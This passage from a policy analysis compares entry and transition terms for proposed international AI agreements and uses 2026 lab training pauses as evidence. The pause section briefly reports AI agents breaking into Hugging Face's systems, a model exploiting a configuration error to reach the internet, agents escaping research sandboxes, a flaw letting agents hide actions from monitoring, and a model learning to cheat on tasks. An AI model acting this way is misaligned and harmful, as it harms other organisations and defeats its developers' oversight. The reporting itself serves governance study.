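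In the first phase, which lasts 18 to 24 months, governments negotiate and ratify a charter, and experts write standards for tracking computing power and inspecting facilities. In the second phase, which lasts 24 to 36 months, IAIGO builds regional research centres and runs four pilot programmes. In the third phase, IAIGO becomes fully operational and enforces the moratorium. This phase starts three to four years after the treaty's adoption according to Christoph's main text, but in the fifth year according to the appendix.

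These phases describe the agency's own growth and set no deadlines for members. The charter would commit member states to enforce the moratorium at home, but Christoph does not say whether that duty starts when they join or when IAIGO begins enforcement. If it starts when they join, members would be bound for years before anyone checked their compliance. If it starts when enforcement begins, every member would get a grace period of about four years, regardless of need.

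Developers could do a lot of training in four years. IAIGO would monitor computing facilities capable of more than $10^{18}$ operations per second, and developers would have to report runs above 1,000 petaflop-days, or $8.64 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. A facility at the monitoring threshold could complete a run of that size in one day at full speed. It would need only about 500 H100s, based on the chip speeds MIRI uses, and large data centres have many thousands of such chips. At half speed for four years, the same facility could perform about $6.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, or 63 times the amount that the MIRI draft forbids.

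IAIGO's pilot comes close to staged monitoring of members, as it would test its tracking system with Amazon, Google and Microsoft in North America and the European Union before extending it to all member states. Starting with willing companies is a sensible way to find out whether the technique works, but American data centres would be monitored well before Chinese ones. A US government might refuse to go first without a date for monitoring to begin in China.

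Christoph suggests "phased entry mechanisms" that let hesitant states observe at first and join later without significant penalties. These states could also opt in to parts of the system, such as security protocols or access to computing resources, without ratifying the whole treaty. Opting in to security protocols would do no harm, but a state could use the computing resources while staying outside the moratorium. Access to them is also one of the agency's best inducements to join. Christoph elsewhere proposes giving early adopters priority access to research and members preferential access to computing. Those rewards would be much less attractive if observers could get the same things without joining.

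The penalties come in three tiers. Unauthorised AGI development brings fines and immediate limits on computing access, and may lead to prosecution. Failure to report significant computing use brings audits, fines and a temporary suspension of research, while delayed reporting requires only a corrective plan and extra monitoring. The plan must have measurable milestones and a timeline, so it resembles a transition period for a member already in breach. But Christoph does not say how many days late a report must be before it counts as a failure to report, so a government with an unfinished chip register would likely claim that its report was only delayed.

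The heaviest sanctions take longer to lift. An offender must show full compliance for 24 months, accept enhanced monitoring and open its AGI research to inspection. These terms are stricter than anything IAIGO asks of a new member, and a version of them would work quite well as an entry condition for a state with a record of secret projects.

The proposal has no rule on extensions. If IAIGO treated them as critical decisions, they would need two-thirds of the weighted votes in its General Assembly and so would be hard to win. The same majority would also make it hard to tighten the rules. A member or coalition may hold up to 40 percent of the votes, and anything above a third is enough to block a decision, so a bloc of late members could stop a tougher timetable.

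### Waiting for the other superpower

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, a campaign for a new global AI organisation, addresses what happens if only one of the United States and China joins, which the other proposals mostly do not. Its 2024 plan starts with perhaps seven diverse states, which would agree on how to elect an assembly to write the treaty. The resulting organisation would ban unsafe AI and run a public laboratory costing 15 billion dollars or more. The United States and China may join at any stage, but the participation of whichever joins first "will be held in suspension until the other one also joins."

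The difficulty is that neither power wants to be bound alone. Suppose the United States values an agreement that binds both countries at $a$, and that being bound while China remains free would cost it $c$. If it thinks China will join with probability $p$, joining first is worthwhile only when

$$pa > (1-p)c$$

If $a$ is 50 and $c$ is 150, in any unit, the United States would join only if it were more than 75 percent sure that China would follow. With suspension, the United States loses nothing by joining alone, so $c$ is zero and even a small chance that China will follow is enough reason to join.

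Suspension also removes the incentive to hold out. Under an ordinary treaty, China could stay outside and overtake the United States once the United States had stopped its large training runs. Under this plan, neither country would be limited until China joined, so American companies would keep training and China would gain no lead by waiting.

The plan assumes that both governments prefer mutual limits to none. A government that expects to win the race has no reason to join, and suspension won't give it one. The plan also sets no time limit. Each government could say it was waiting for the other, as it might without a treaty, but one of them would now have credit for joining.

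The plan doesn't say what obligations a suspended member has. If suspension means that the treaty is not yet in force for that state, the state would probably count as a contracting state and have only the duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. That duty lapses if entry into force is unduly delayed, so it would weaken the longer the rival stayed away.

Requiring the suspended member to halt its large runs would bring back the original problem, since it would again be bound alone. A duty to report would burden it much less, because the state could register its large data centres and give notice of big training runs while its companies kept working. It should have no vote and no access to the joint laboratory until its participation began, and the offer should expire after a fixed period unless the members renewed it.

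The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative also promises "significant temporary economic and voting advantages" to states and superpowers that join early. This seems hard to reconcile with suspension. If the advantages ran from the date of joining, a superpower might use them up while still suspended. If they ran from the end of the suspension, both superpowers would start together, so neither would gain by joining first. Granting the economic advantages during suspension would be worse still, because the state would benefit before it had begun to perform its duties.

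### The terms side by side

| Proposal | First duty on joining | Length of transition | Who may extend it | Penalty for lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Prohibit all systems above $10^{24}$ FLOP, including existing ones | None after entry into force, which comes 30 days after deposit for later joiners | Nobody, unless the parties amend the treaty | None stated |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Accept shared objectives and principles; other duties come with each protocol | Left to each protocol | Left to each protocol; a Council would decide amendments to the safety protocol | Left to each protocol; the Council could apply sanctions under the safety protocol |
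| Christoph | Enforce the moratorium at home, from an unclear date | None for members; the agency needs about four years to reach full operation | Not stated | Corrective plan for late reports; fines and audits for missing ones |
| Harnessing AI Risk Initiative | None stated for a suspended superpower; the assembly would write other states' duties | Until the other superpower joins, without limit | The other superpower, in effect, by staying out | None stated |

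The gaps in the extension column have different causes. Miotti's treaty has no extensions because it is strict, and a late party would be in breach. The other three proposals set no deadlines for members, which is much more lenient than allowing extensions.

### The body that OpenAI backed in 2026

On 13 May 2026, hours before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a US-led global AI governance body that included China. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), Lehane said it could resemble the IAEA. One way to set it up would be to connect the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests AI models, with other countries' AI safety institutes.

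A network of institutes would suit phased entry. Chinese and American experts could compare testing methods before either government accepted a limit, and inspections could follow. But Lehane did not propose such stages or name any conditions that China would have to meet.

The nearest thing to an entry term is in the US-led international forum that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed in the *Financial Times* in July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would make AI technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Read strictly, a member still working towards compliance would get no technology until it finished. That would be a good incentive for a country that depends on American models, but a much weaker one for China, whose companies build their own.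 SiliconANGLE also noted that enforcement was an open question, because outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre.

Two weeks later the company described a sequence for the United States. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, argued that American states should align their laws, Congress should then pass a national standard, and that standard should become the foundation of a global framework based on democratic values. The statement does not mention China. In the same week Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body as a starting point for international rules. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* doubted that China would heed his call. A country that had no part in writing the standard may well ask for more than extra time when invited to join.

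The American government is a further obstacle. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported in June that the White House did not want to give international organisations authority over AI standards. China hosts a rival body, and Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) reported that 29 countries signed its founding treaty in July.

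### A framework without dates

One objection to starting with few obligations is that the binding ones may never follow. States would get credit for joining a convention on AI safety and could then spend years discussing the safety protocol while their companies trained larger models.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues accept that risk for several reasons. Broad principles are quicker to agree on than detailed rules, and separate protocols keep a dispute over one subject, such as military AI, from delaying work on another, such as catastrophic accidents. They expect safety to be one of the easier subjects to agree on because no country wants a catastrophe. A core group could adopt the safety protocol first and aim for universal membership later. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also don't know how fast AI will advance or how well safety methods will work, so they want a system that can tighten or relax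 its limits as the evidence changes.

The argument from flexibility is weaker than it looks, because the bodies that would adjust to new evidence all belong to the safety protocol. They are a political council, a scientific commission, an agency, a laboratory and a body to settle disputes. If the protocol stalled, the convention might have only its conference, with no agency to tighten requirements.

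The paper cites two existing framework conventions, on climate change and on organised crime, whose protocols had very different histories. States adopted the climate convention in 1992 but did not agree on the Kyoto Protocol, the first with binding limits on emissions, until 1997. It entered into force in 2005, and the United States never ratified it. States adopted the crime convention and its protocols on human trafficking and migrant smuggling on the same day in 2000, and all three were in force by early 2004. Timing can't explain the whole difference, because cutting emissions is much more expensive than outlawing human trafficking. Governments could also join the crime convention without accepting either protocol. But because both protocols were ready for signature together with the convention, the rules on trafficking and smuggling did not have to wait for another round of negotiations.

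Cass-Beggs and colleagues seem to want something closer to the crime model, since they call for both the convention and the first protocol as soon as possible. They think severe harm from AI could be only a few years away, in which case a protocol that took as long as Kyoto would come too late. They also admit that nobody has yet worked out how to get states to join institutions that limit their own AI development, and a framework convention postpones that problem without making it easier.

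Events in 2026 give some support to both sides. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the two countries should keep their talks to a modest exchange of technical practice, excluding arms-control-style negotiation, export controls and access to American models. Such talks require so little that governments might hold them. Even so, a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled because one side sent political officials and the other sent technical experts.

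Light commitments can also be slow to take effect. In September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, which would not require either country to stop any training runs. The mechanism was still not operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), though two months is not long in diplomacy.

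Other proposals would make the rules enforceable from the start. When AI companies offered the G7 governments a common framework for setting standards, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged governments to accept on condition that the resulting standards were enforceable. The equivalent for a framework convention would be to delay opening it for signature until the safety protocol was ready.

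A convention can also make a protocol compulsory. The 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons requires each new party to accept at least two of its protocols. An AI convention could require the safety protocol in particular, with a transition period counted from each state's accession. Some governments that would have signed the principles alone would then not join. Their absence would be a loss if they had frontier developers, although the principles alone would not have restrained those developers.

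## AI models and training runs already under way when the rules begin

How long a transition period should last depends on how long it takes to wind down an AI project. No state has yet had to do that under a treaty, but the European Union has written grace periods for existing AI models into law and postponed some of its deadlines. In 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their training for safety reasons. The EU's timelines were measured in years and the companies' in days or weeks, partly because they covered different kinds of work.

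### Two years for models already on the market

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began on 2 August 2025. Developers must document how they built a model, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a policy on copyright. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Under Article 111, developers of models that were on the EU market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

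The date that counts is the model's release. A developer with a half-trained model on 2 August 2025 got no extra time and had to comply on the day it put the model on the market. There is a reason for this difference, since a developer can keep proper records of a run in progress but may be unable to reconstruct what went into a model it trained three years ago. The drawback is that the cut-off rewards haste. A company that released a model in July 2025 had two years to comply, while one that released the same model a month later had none. (Enforcement was gentler than this suggests, because the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.)

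The EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which already had later deadlines. Systems for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing originally had to comply by 2 August 2026, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices by 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed the first deadline by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by twelve months, to 2 August 2028.

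The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards were late. The Act states many requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and relies on two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to fill in the detail. The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but the two bodies missed that deadline. A firm that went ahead without the standards would have had to guess their requirements and might have had to redo the work. The Commission also wanted to lighten the burden on firms, especially smaller ones.

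Digital-rights groups objected that people whom a faulty system turns down for a job or a loan must wait longer for protection, and that firms which prepared on time gained nothing by it. The sixteen-month postponement can also create permanent exemptions. Article 111 largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, until someone changes their design significantly, and the Commission proposed to move that cut-off along with the deadline. A private firm's hiring system that went on sale in early 2027 would have had to comply under the old dates but may never have to under the new ones.

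The rules for general-purpose models also depended on a document that came late. Their code of practice was due in May 2025 and came out in July, three weeks before the duties began, but the Commission kept to the August date. Late guidance therefore doesn't have to move a deadline, although a ten-week delay is much easier to manage than standards that aren't ready by the deadline. In that case, the regulator can either enforce vague rules or give everyone more time, including the firms that could have complied. Industry experts also help write the standards, so some of the people who would benefit from a delay could cause one.

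An AI treaty could avoid much of this by separating the duties that need a standard from those that don't. A limit on training computation is a number, so states can obey it from the first day. A duty to keep model weights "adequately" secure needs a standard, so the treaty should include a rough interim one that applies until experts agree on a better one. If the final standard is late, states would still have a crude rule to follow, which is better than having none.

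### How fast OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer and restarted on 28 August, with some smaller experimental runs still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

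OpenAI paused training in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research environments, and they found several ways out. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

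Anthropic had its own incidents, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended the riskier reinforcement-learning environments (the sets of tasks on which a model practises) for several weeks. By 31 August both kinds of test were running again and most of the training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring software.

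By late October Anthropic had gone further and decided to delay a run that had not yet begun. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that pretraining of the next model, the first stage of building it, would start in January 2027 instead of November. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that the company would wait longer if its security and safety work was not good enough by then. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

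None of these statements gives the number of hours between a decision to stop and the halt, but OpenAI's new alarm procedure suggests that it can be small. When OpenAI's monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Given this procedure, a government would find it hard to argue that it needed four months to stop a training run in a known building.

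### What carried on, and who could check

Both companies stopped much less than the word "pause" suggests. OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products during its August pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic also continued small-scale research and development during its delay. OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) found no general halt to releases at either company.

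Frontier training has several stages, so a treaty clause pausing it would have to name every stage it covers. Otherwise, a state could stop pretraining a half-finished model, start reinforcement learning on it, and claim to be observing the pause.

Outside checks were weak. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Two AI safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had examined OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

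Governments had no formal part in deciding when work could resume. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of Astra's delay. The article also notes that Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control, but rolled the promise back in February 2026. A state would find it harder to roll back a treaty commitment.

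Anthropic's pretraining delay is even harder to check, because there was no run to watch. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. The post still accepts that Anthropic moved something. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. For now, securities law may be the best outside check on the claim. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic also agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices, which could eventually provide a better check.

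The pauses are therefore good evidence of how quickly a developer can stop, but they provide little evidence that a reluctant developer would. Each company chose what to stop and when to resume. OpenAI also had a strong motive to stop because its agents had just attacked another firm. The state in the example wants its model and has had no similar incident.

The order of events in the pauses is still worth copying. The companies stopped risky work first and restarted it as the safeguards came in, so they lost money and research time every day their preparations were unfinished. Under the EU's postponement, firms can go on selling high-risk systems while the standards remain unfinished, and other people bear the consequences of the delay. An agency that copied the companies' approach would need its own inspectors to decide when work could restart.

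### Days for the run, months for the buildings

Moving work to a more secure environment took much longer than stopping it. When OpenAI described its first pause on 18 August, a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still on hold because engineers had not finished moving them. The company was moving safety and alignment work first.

Anthropic's experience was similar. In April it froze all changes to its main reinforcement-learning environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system for checking them, and it found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. The same spring it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to product work. Most teams had met them by early summer.

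Constructing buildings takes longest. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that put the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far at around four months. The fastest planned schedule for a one-gigawatt data centre is twelve months. The MIRI draft's 120-day deadline for registering and consolidating chips is therefore about as long as the fastest build on record. A state could meet the deadline if its existing data centres had enough spare room and power, but probably not if it had to build new ones.

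If a treaty set a single deadline for all this work, it would have to allow enough time for the construction, and the training run could continue for just as long. Separate deadlines would be better. Training could stop within three days of accession, and inspectors could secure the weights within two weeks. Installing monitoring equipment at the largest sites might take a month or two, and moving chips out of small sites up to a year. Until they are moved, those chips could stay switched off or run under the supervision of temporary inspectors. These periods are only suggestions, but judging by the 2026 pauses, three days seems to be more than enough time to stop training.

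### The cost of waiting

One common measure of AI ability is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a system can complete. Suppose this length doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates. After $t$ months it has grown by a factor of

$$2^{t/4}$$

| Period | Length | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 1.06-fold |
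| Anthropic's pretraining delay, at its minimum | 6 weeks | 1.3-fold |
| The MIRI draft's chip deadline | 120 days | about 2-fold |
| Time left in the example state's run | 6 months | 2.8-fold |
| The MIRI draft's withdrawal notice | 12 months | 8-fold |
| The EU's longer postponement | 16 months | 16-fold |
| The EU's grace period for existing models | 2 years | 64-fold |

If the best systems could do a day's work when a state joined, they could do about two days' work after 120 days and 64 days' work, roughly three working months, after two years. A regulator that wrote its rules for the systems available when the state joined would by then be applying them to much more capable ones.

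These figures are extrapolations, and the later ones are much less reliable than the earlier ones. They assume that the recent pace continues, and they describe the leading systems, which any given state may not keep up with. A treaty that stopped most large training runs would also slow the trend. The table applies best if a grace period lets members carry on exactly as before.

The pace could also increase. UNN reported that, according to a November study by METR, Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast because AI was helping with the work. If the doubling time fell to two months, 120 days would allow about a fourfold increase and two years a 4,096-fold one. The two-year figure is hard to take seriously, which is a reason to avoid long grace periods whose effects nobody can estimate.

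### Four terms for a half-finished run

The state from the earlier example has a training run with six months left. Suppose the run is planned to use $10^{27}$ FLOP and is half finished. The state already has a partly trained model that has taken $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, 500 times the MIRI limit. At the chip speeds MIRI uses, the second half would occupy about 32,000 H100s for six months.

The agency could offer four different terms.

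| Term | When training stops | What the state has after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Halt at once | Within days | The half-trained model, unless the terms say otherwise |
| Finish under inspection | After six months | A complete frontier model |
| Freeze the run and seal the weights | Within days | A half-trained model that it may not open |
| Keep only existing models in use | Within days | The models it had finished before joining |

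An immediate halt is the simplest option, and the 2026 pauses suggest that it is practical. But developers save copies of a model throughout training, so the latest copy would survive a halt. Under the MIRI draft, this copy would arguably count as a legacy model. The state could use it and even train it further by $10^{23}$ FLOP, or 0.02 percent of the computation it had already received. That extra training would be very small, but a model halfway through a frontier run may already be better than any the state has released.

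A halt to training can also be hard to verify. Inspectors can tell from a data centre's power supply that it has shut down, but the companies kept serving customers during their pauses, and a state would want to do the same. Inspectors would then have to distinguish training from ordinary use in a data centre that is still running.

Some researchers want the halt to come before any treaty. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Negotiations would follow, and if they failed, development would resume as slowly as possible. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China. Amodei considers a pause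 "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Their dispute concerns a whole country's research, but the example state would face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Halting its run before the talks would show good faith but leave it with less to bargain with.

Letting the state finish its training run under inspection would bring it into the agency with the least resistance, and inspectors would learn a lot from watching a large run. But the agency would be licensing what it exists to prevent. The danger can also arise before training ends, since OpenAI's September incident involved a research model inside the company. Inspectors would therefore need to monitor what the model did as well as how much computation it used. This would take a lot of computing. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing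 as the inference it monitors.

A time limit would not help much. If the agency allowed 120 days instead of six months, the state could still finish by using about 49,000 chips instead of 32,000, assuming the extra chips worked as efficiently as the others. The permit would have to cap the remaining computation, and it could cover only runs that had begun before negotiators first discussed the exemption. Without that cut-off, every applicant would have a reason to start a large run before joining.

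Freezing the run would set the state back less than losing it. Engineers would save the weights and everything else needed to resume training, inspectors would encrypt the files, and the state and the agency would each hold part of the key. Stopping this way need not waste the earlier work. In February 2026, Anthropic found that a model in training was learning to cheat on its tasks, discarded three days of training and resumed from a saved copy.

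In the earlier example, the finished model was worth 600 million dollars to the state. Suppose the state sees an even chance that the agency will relax its limits while the model is still worth 300 million. The sealed weights are then worth 150 million to it, and the net gain from breaking the rules falls from 600 million to 450 million. That may not be enough to change the state's decision, but the agency gives up very little by making the concession, as long as the seal holds.

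Sealing the weights might not work, because a government could secretly keep a copy. Inspectors can count chemical shells in a bunker, but nobody can prove that a file has not been copied. To finish the run from a secret copy, the government would need 32,000 H100s for six months, or 100,000 for about 58 days. Sealing the weights therefore offers little protection unless the agency also knows where the chips are. Even a good register of chips might miss the much smaller number needed to use the half-trained model as it is.

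The treaty would also have to specify when the weights can be unsealed. Finke warns that if an agreement has a fixed expiry date, developers who expect no renewal can spend the time before it preparing to expand. A state with a date for the return of its weights could likewise prepare by gathering data and chips. The agency should therefore unseal the weights only after a new decision that training at that scale is safe.

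Under the fourth set of terms, the state deletes the half-trained model and keeps using the models it has already finished. Its companies keep their current customers and income, so the only loss is the unfinished run. The agency would need a cut-off date in the past, to prevent a rush of last-minute releases, and a limit on further training. It would also need a rule on using existing models to build better ones, since AI now does part of that work.

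Amodei has proposed a rule of this last kind for national law. A developer with a markedly more capable model would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and the authorities could extend the wait. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on itself, with an exemption for security and safety research. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides which research counts as safety work. The extension clause is still a useful model for a treaty because it keeps a restriction in place while the regulator takes more time to decide, whereas the EU's extension prolonged a freedom.

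The third and fourth terms work best together. The state would stop training within days, seal the half-trained model and keep using its older models under limits. If the state would accept deletion of the half-trained model, the agency should prefer that, because a deleted file needs no guarding, though undeclared copies would remain a risk in either case. Letting a state finish training under inspection makes sense only as a last resort, when it would otherwise stay outside the agency and finish without inspection. Whether the agency ever has to make that offer depends on how much pressure its members can put on outsiders.

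### Four months' notice to leave

A state with sealed weights may want them back if it leaves, so the rules for leaving affect the terms on which states join. Finke considers an agreement between the NATO countries and China that caps training computation, and assumes that no party can switch off another's chips. The agreement would last five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Any party could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, whereas the MIRI draft requires twelve.

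The four-month notice period is based on how long data centres take to build. Finke imagines a non-member, previously far behind, that acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre for them. The members would want to be free of the cap before the non-member caught up. The fastest build so far took around four months, so a member that gave four months' notice when construction began would be free at about the time the data centre was ready. With twelve months' notice, it might stay bound for another eight months. Four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

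The argument depends on someone noticing the construction at once. If intelligence services found the site two months late, the newcomer would have a two-month start. Finke acknowledges that building times could fall, and that the calculation assumes members cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's growth in computing power. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

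A short notice period also helps a state that wants its half-finished model back. If the agency returned the weights on the day the state gave notice, the state could finish the run within the four-month notice period using about 48,000 chips. With twelve months' notice, it would need only 16,000. The seal and the training limits must therefore stay in force until the withdrawal takes effect.

After that date the two proposals lead to different results. The MIRI draft requires a departing state to give up or destroy its large AI clusters, so the weights would be of limited use to it. Finke's recommendations contain no such condition, so a state leaving under them would have both its weights and its chips. An agency that wanted the shorter notice could require states to forfeit their sealed weights on withdrawal. A state would probably accept that more readily than deletion on the day it joined,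 because it would lose the weights only if it left.

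## Observers, signatories and provisional bodies

Some states take part in international bodies for years without changing what they do, unlike the state with the sealed weights, which has at least stopped its training run. They attend as observers or sign a treaty and never ratify it, and neither position normally has a deadline. Most states in the newest AI organisation are still only signatories. Two weapons treaties from the 1990s have had such signatories for about thirty years.

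### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement of the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the next day, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). *China's Bid for an AI World Order* (2026), an opinion piece in the Astana Times, notes that the United States, India and the members of the European Union have stayed out.

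The text of the agreement is public, and Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has analysed its main articles. WAICO's purposes are to widen access to AI, narrow the gap between countries with and without it, and deal with its risks. It covers civilian AI only. Any state may apply, and the agreement sets no entry criteria. The clearest duty Magliveras describes is an annual contribution, on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's. None of the duties he describes limits what a member may train, so the state with the unfinished training run could join and continue it.

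Members' duties could grow later. Magliveras thinks WAICO might issue binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. Its Council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting, so a member could be bound by a rule it voted against. Leaving takes at least a year's notice. A government that expects binding rules therefore has some reason to remain a signatory and see what the Council does.

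Signatories also received a title before ratifying. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the 29 states as becoming founding members when they signed. In law they were only signatories, with no contribution to pay and no Council to vote in. But a government that mainly wanted the title already has it, so it gains less from ratifying.

The WAICO agreement enters into force after three ratifications. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November 2026, according to 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later the foreign ministry said that China was the first state to ratify and put the number of founding members at 38, according to 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The agreement therefore still needed at least two more ratifications nearly four months after the ceremony,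 which is not slow for a treaty.

The low threshold could let very few states make the early decisions. The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum. With three members, two could meet and, if both voted, both would have to agree. With 29 members, 20 could meet and 14 could pass a decision. (Magliveras puts the votes needed at one and 13, which would be enough only if somebody present abstained.) The first states to ratify would probably write the rules of procedure, set the scale of contributions and decide on the first new applicants, which is a good reason to ratify early. Magliveras worries that few states will do so, leaving WAICO as little more than a bilateral arrangement.

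States that don't want to join WAICO may still be able to attend its meetings and fund its projects. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* says that the Council may grant observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation. WAICO may also accept money from outside governments and companies if the Council approves.

It is not clear what full members will get that others won't. China has promised 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, but *China's Bid for an AI World Order* describes the offer as open to people from the Global South in general and doesn't mention membership. Kazakhstan said it signed to gain access to a forum for sharing good practice and building its own capacity, according to Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*. RUSI's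 *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that the country has also joined Pax Silica, the American-led rival, because it wants technology from both powers. It is hard to pressure a government by withholding benefits when it has a second supplier.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

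Joining the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI is harder than joining WAICO. Article 30 limits signature to the Council's members, the European Union and the 11 outside states that helped to draft the text, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Once the convention is in force, the Council's Committee of Ministers may invite other states to accede, but only with the consent of every existing party. The preamble, in the Council of Europe's *Rámcový dohovor Rady Európy o umelej inteligencii a ľudských právach* (the Slovak translation), refers to extending cooperation to other states that share the same values.

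The convention enters into force after five ratifications, including at least three from Council members. Magliveras wrote in August 2026 that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed and none had ratified. If so, the convention was not yet in force, and Kenya and Indonesia could not have joined it. Both signed the WAICO agreement on its first day.

When the convention opened for signature, the Council of Europe's Secretary General called it an open treaty with a potentially global reach and hoped that ratifications would follow quickly, according to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024). Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, argues that the convention's future value will depend partly on whether states outside Europe ratify it. The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden, but the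 present White House opposes international authority over AI standards, and US ratification now looks unlikely for some time.

Observers from companies, civil society groups and academia took part in the drafting alongside the governments. Their role after entry into force depends largely on the Conference of the Parties, which will write its own rules of procedure.

The Global Partnership on AI, founded in 2020, has nothing for members to ratify, so it has avoided the problem of unfinished ratification. In July 2024 it merged with the AI work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The merged partnership began with 44 members on an equal footing, six of them from outside the OECD. The main condition for a new member is to adhere to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, a set of non-binding principles. A government can do that without changing a law or stopping a project, so governments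 have little need for observer status. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to the partnership and also appear on SESEC's list of WAICO's founding members.

### Israel and the chemical weapons treaty

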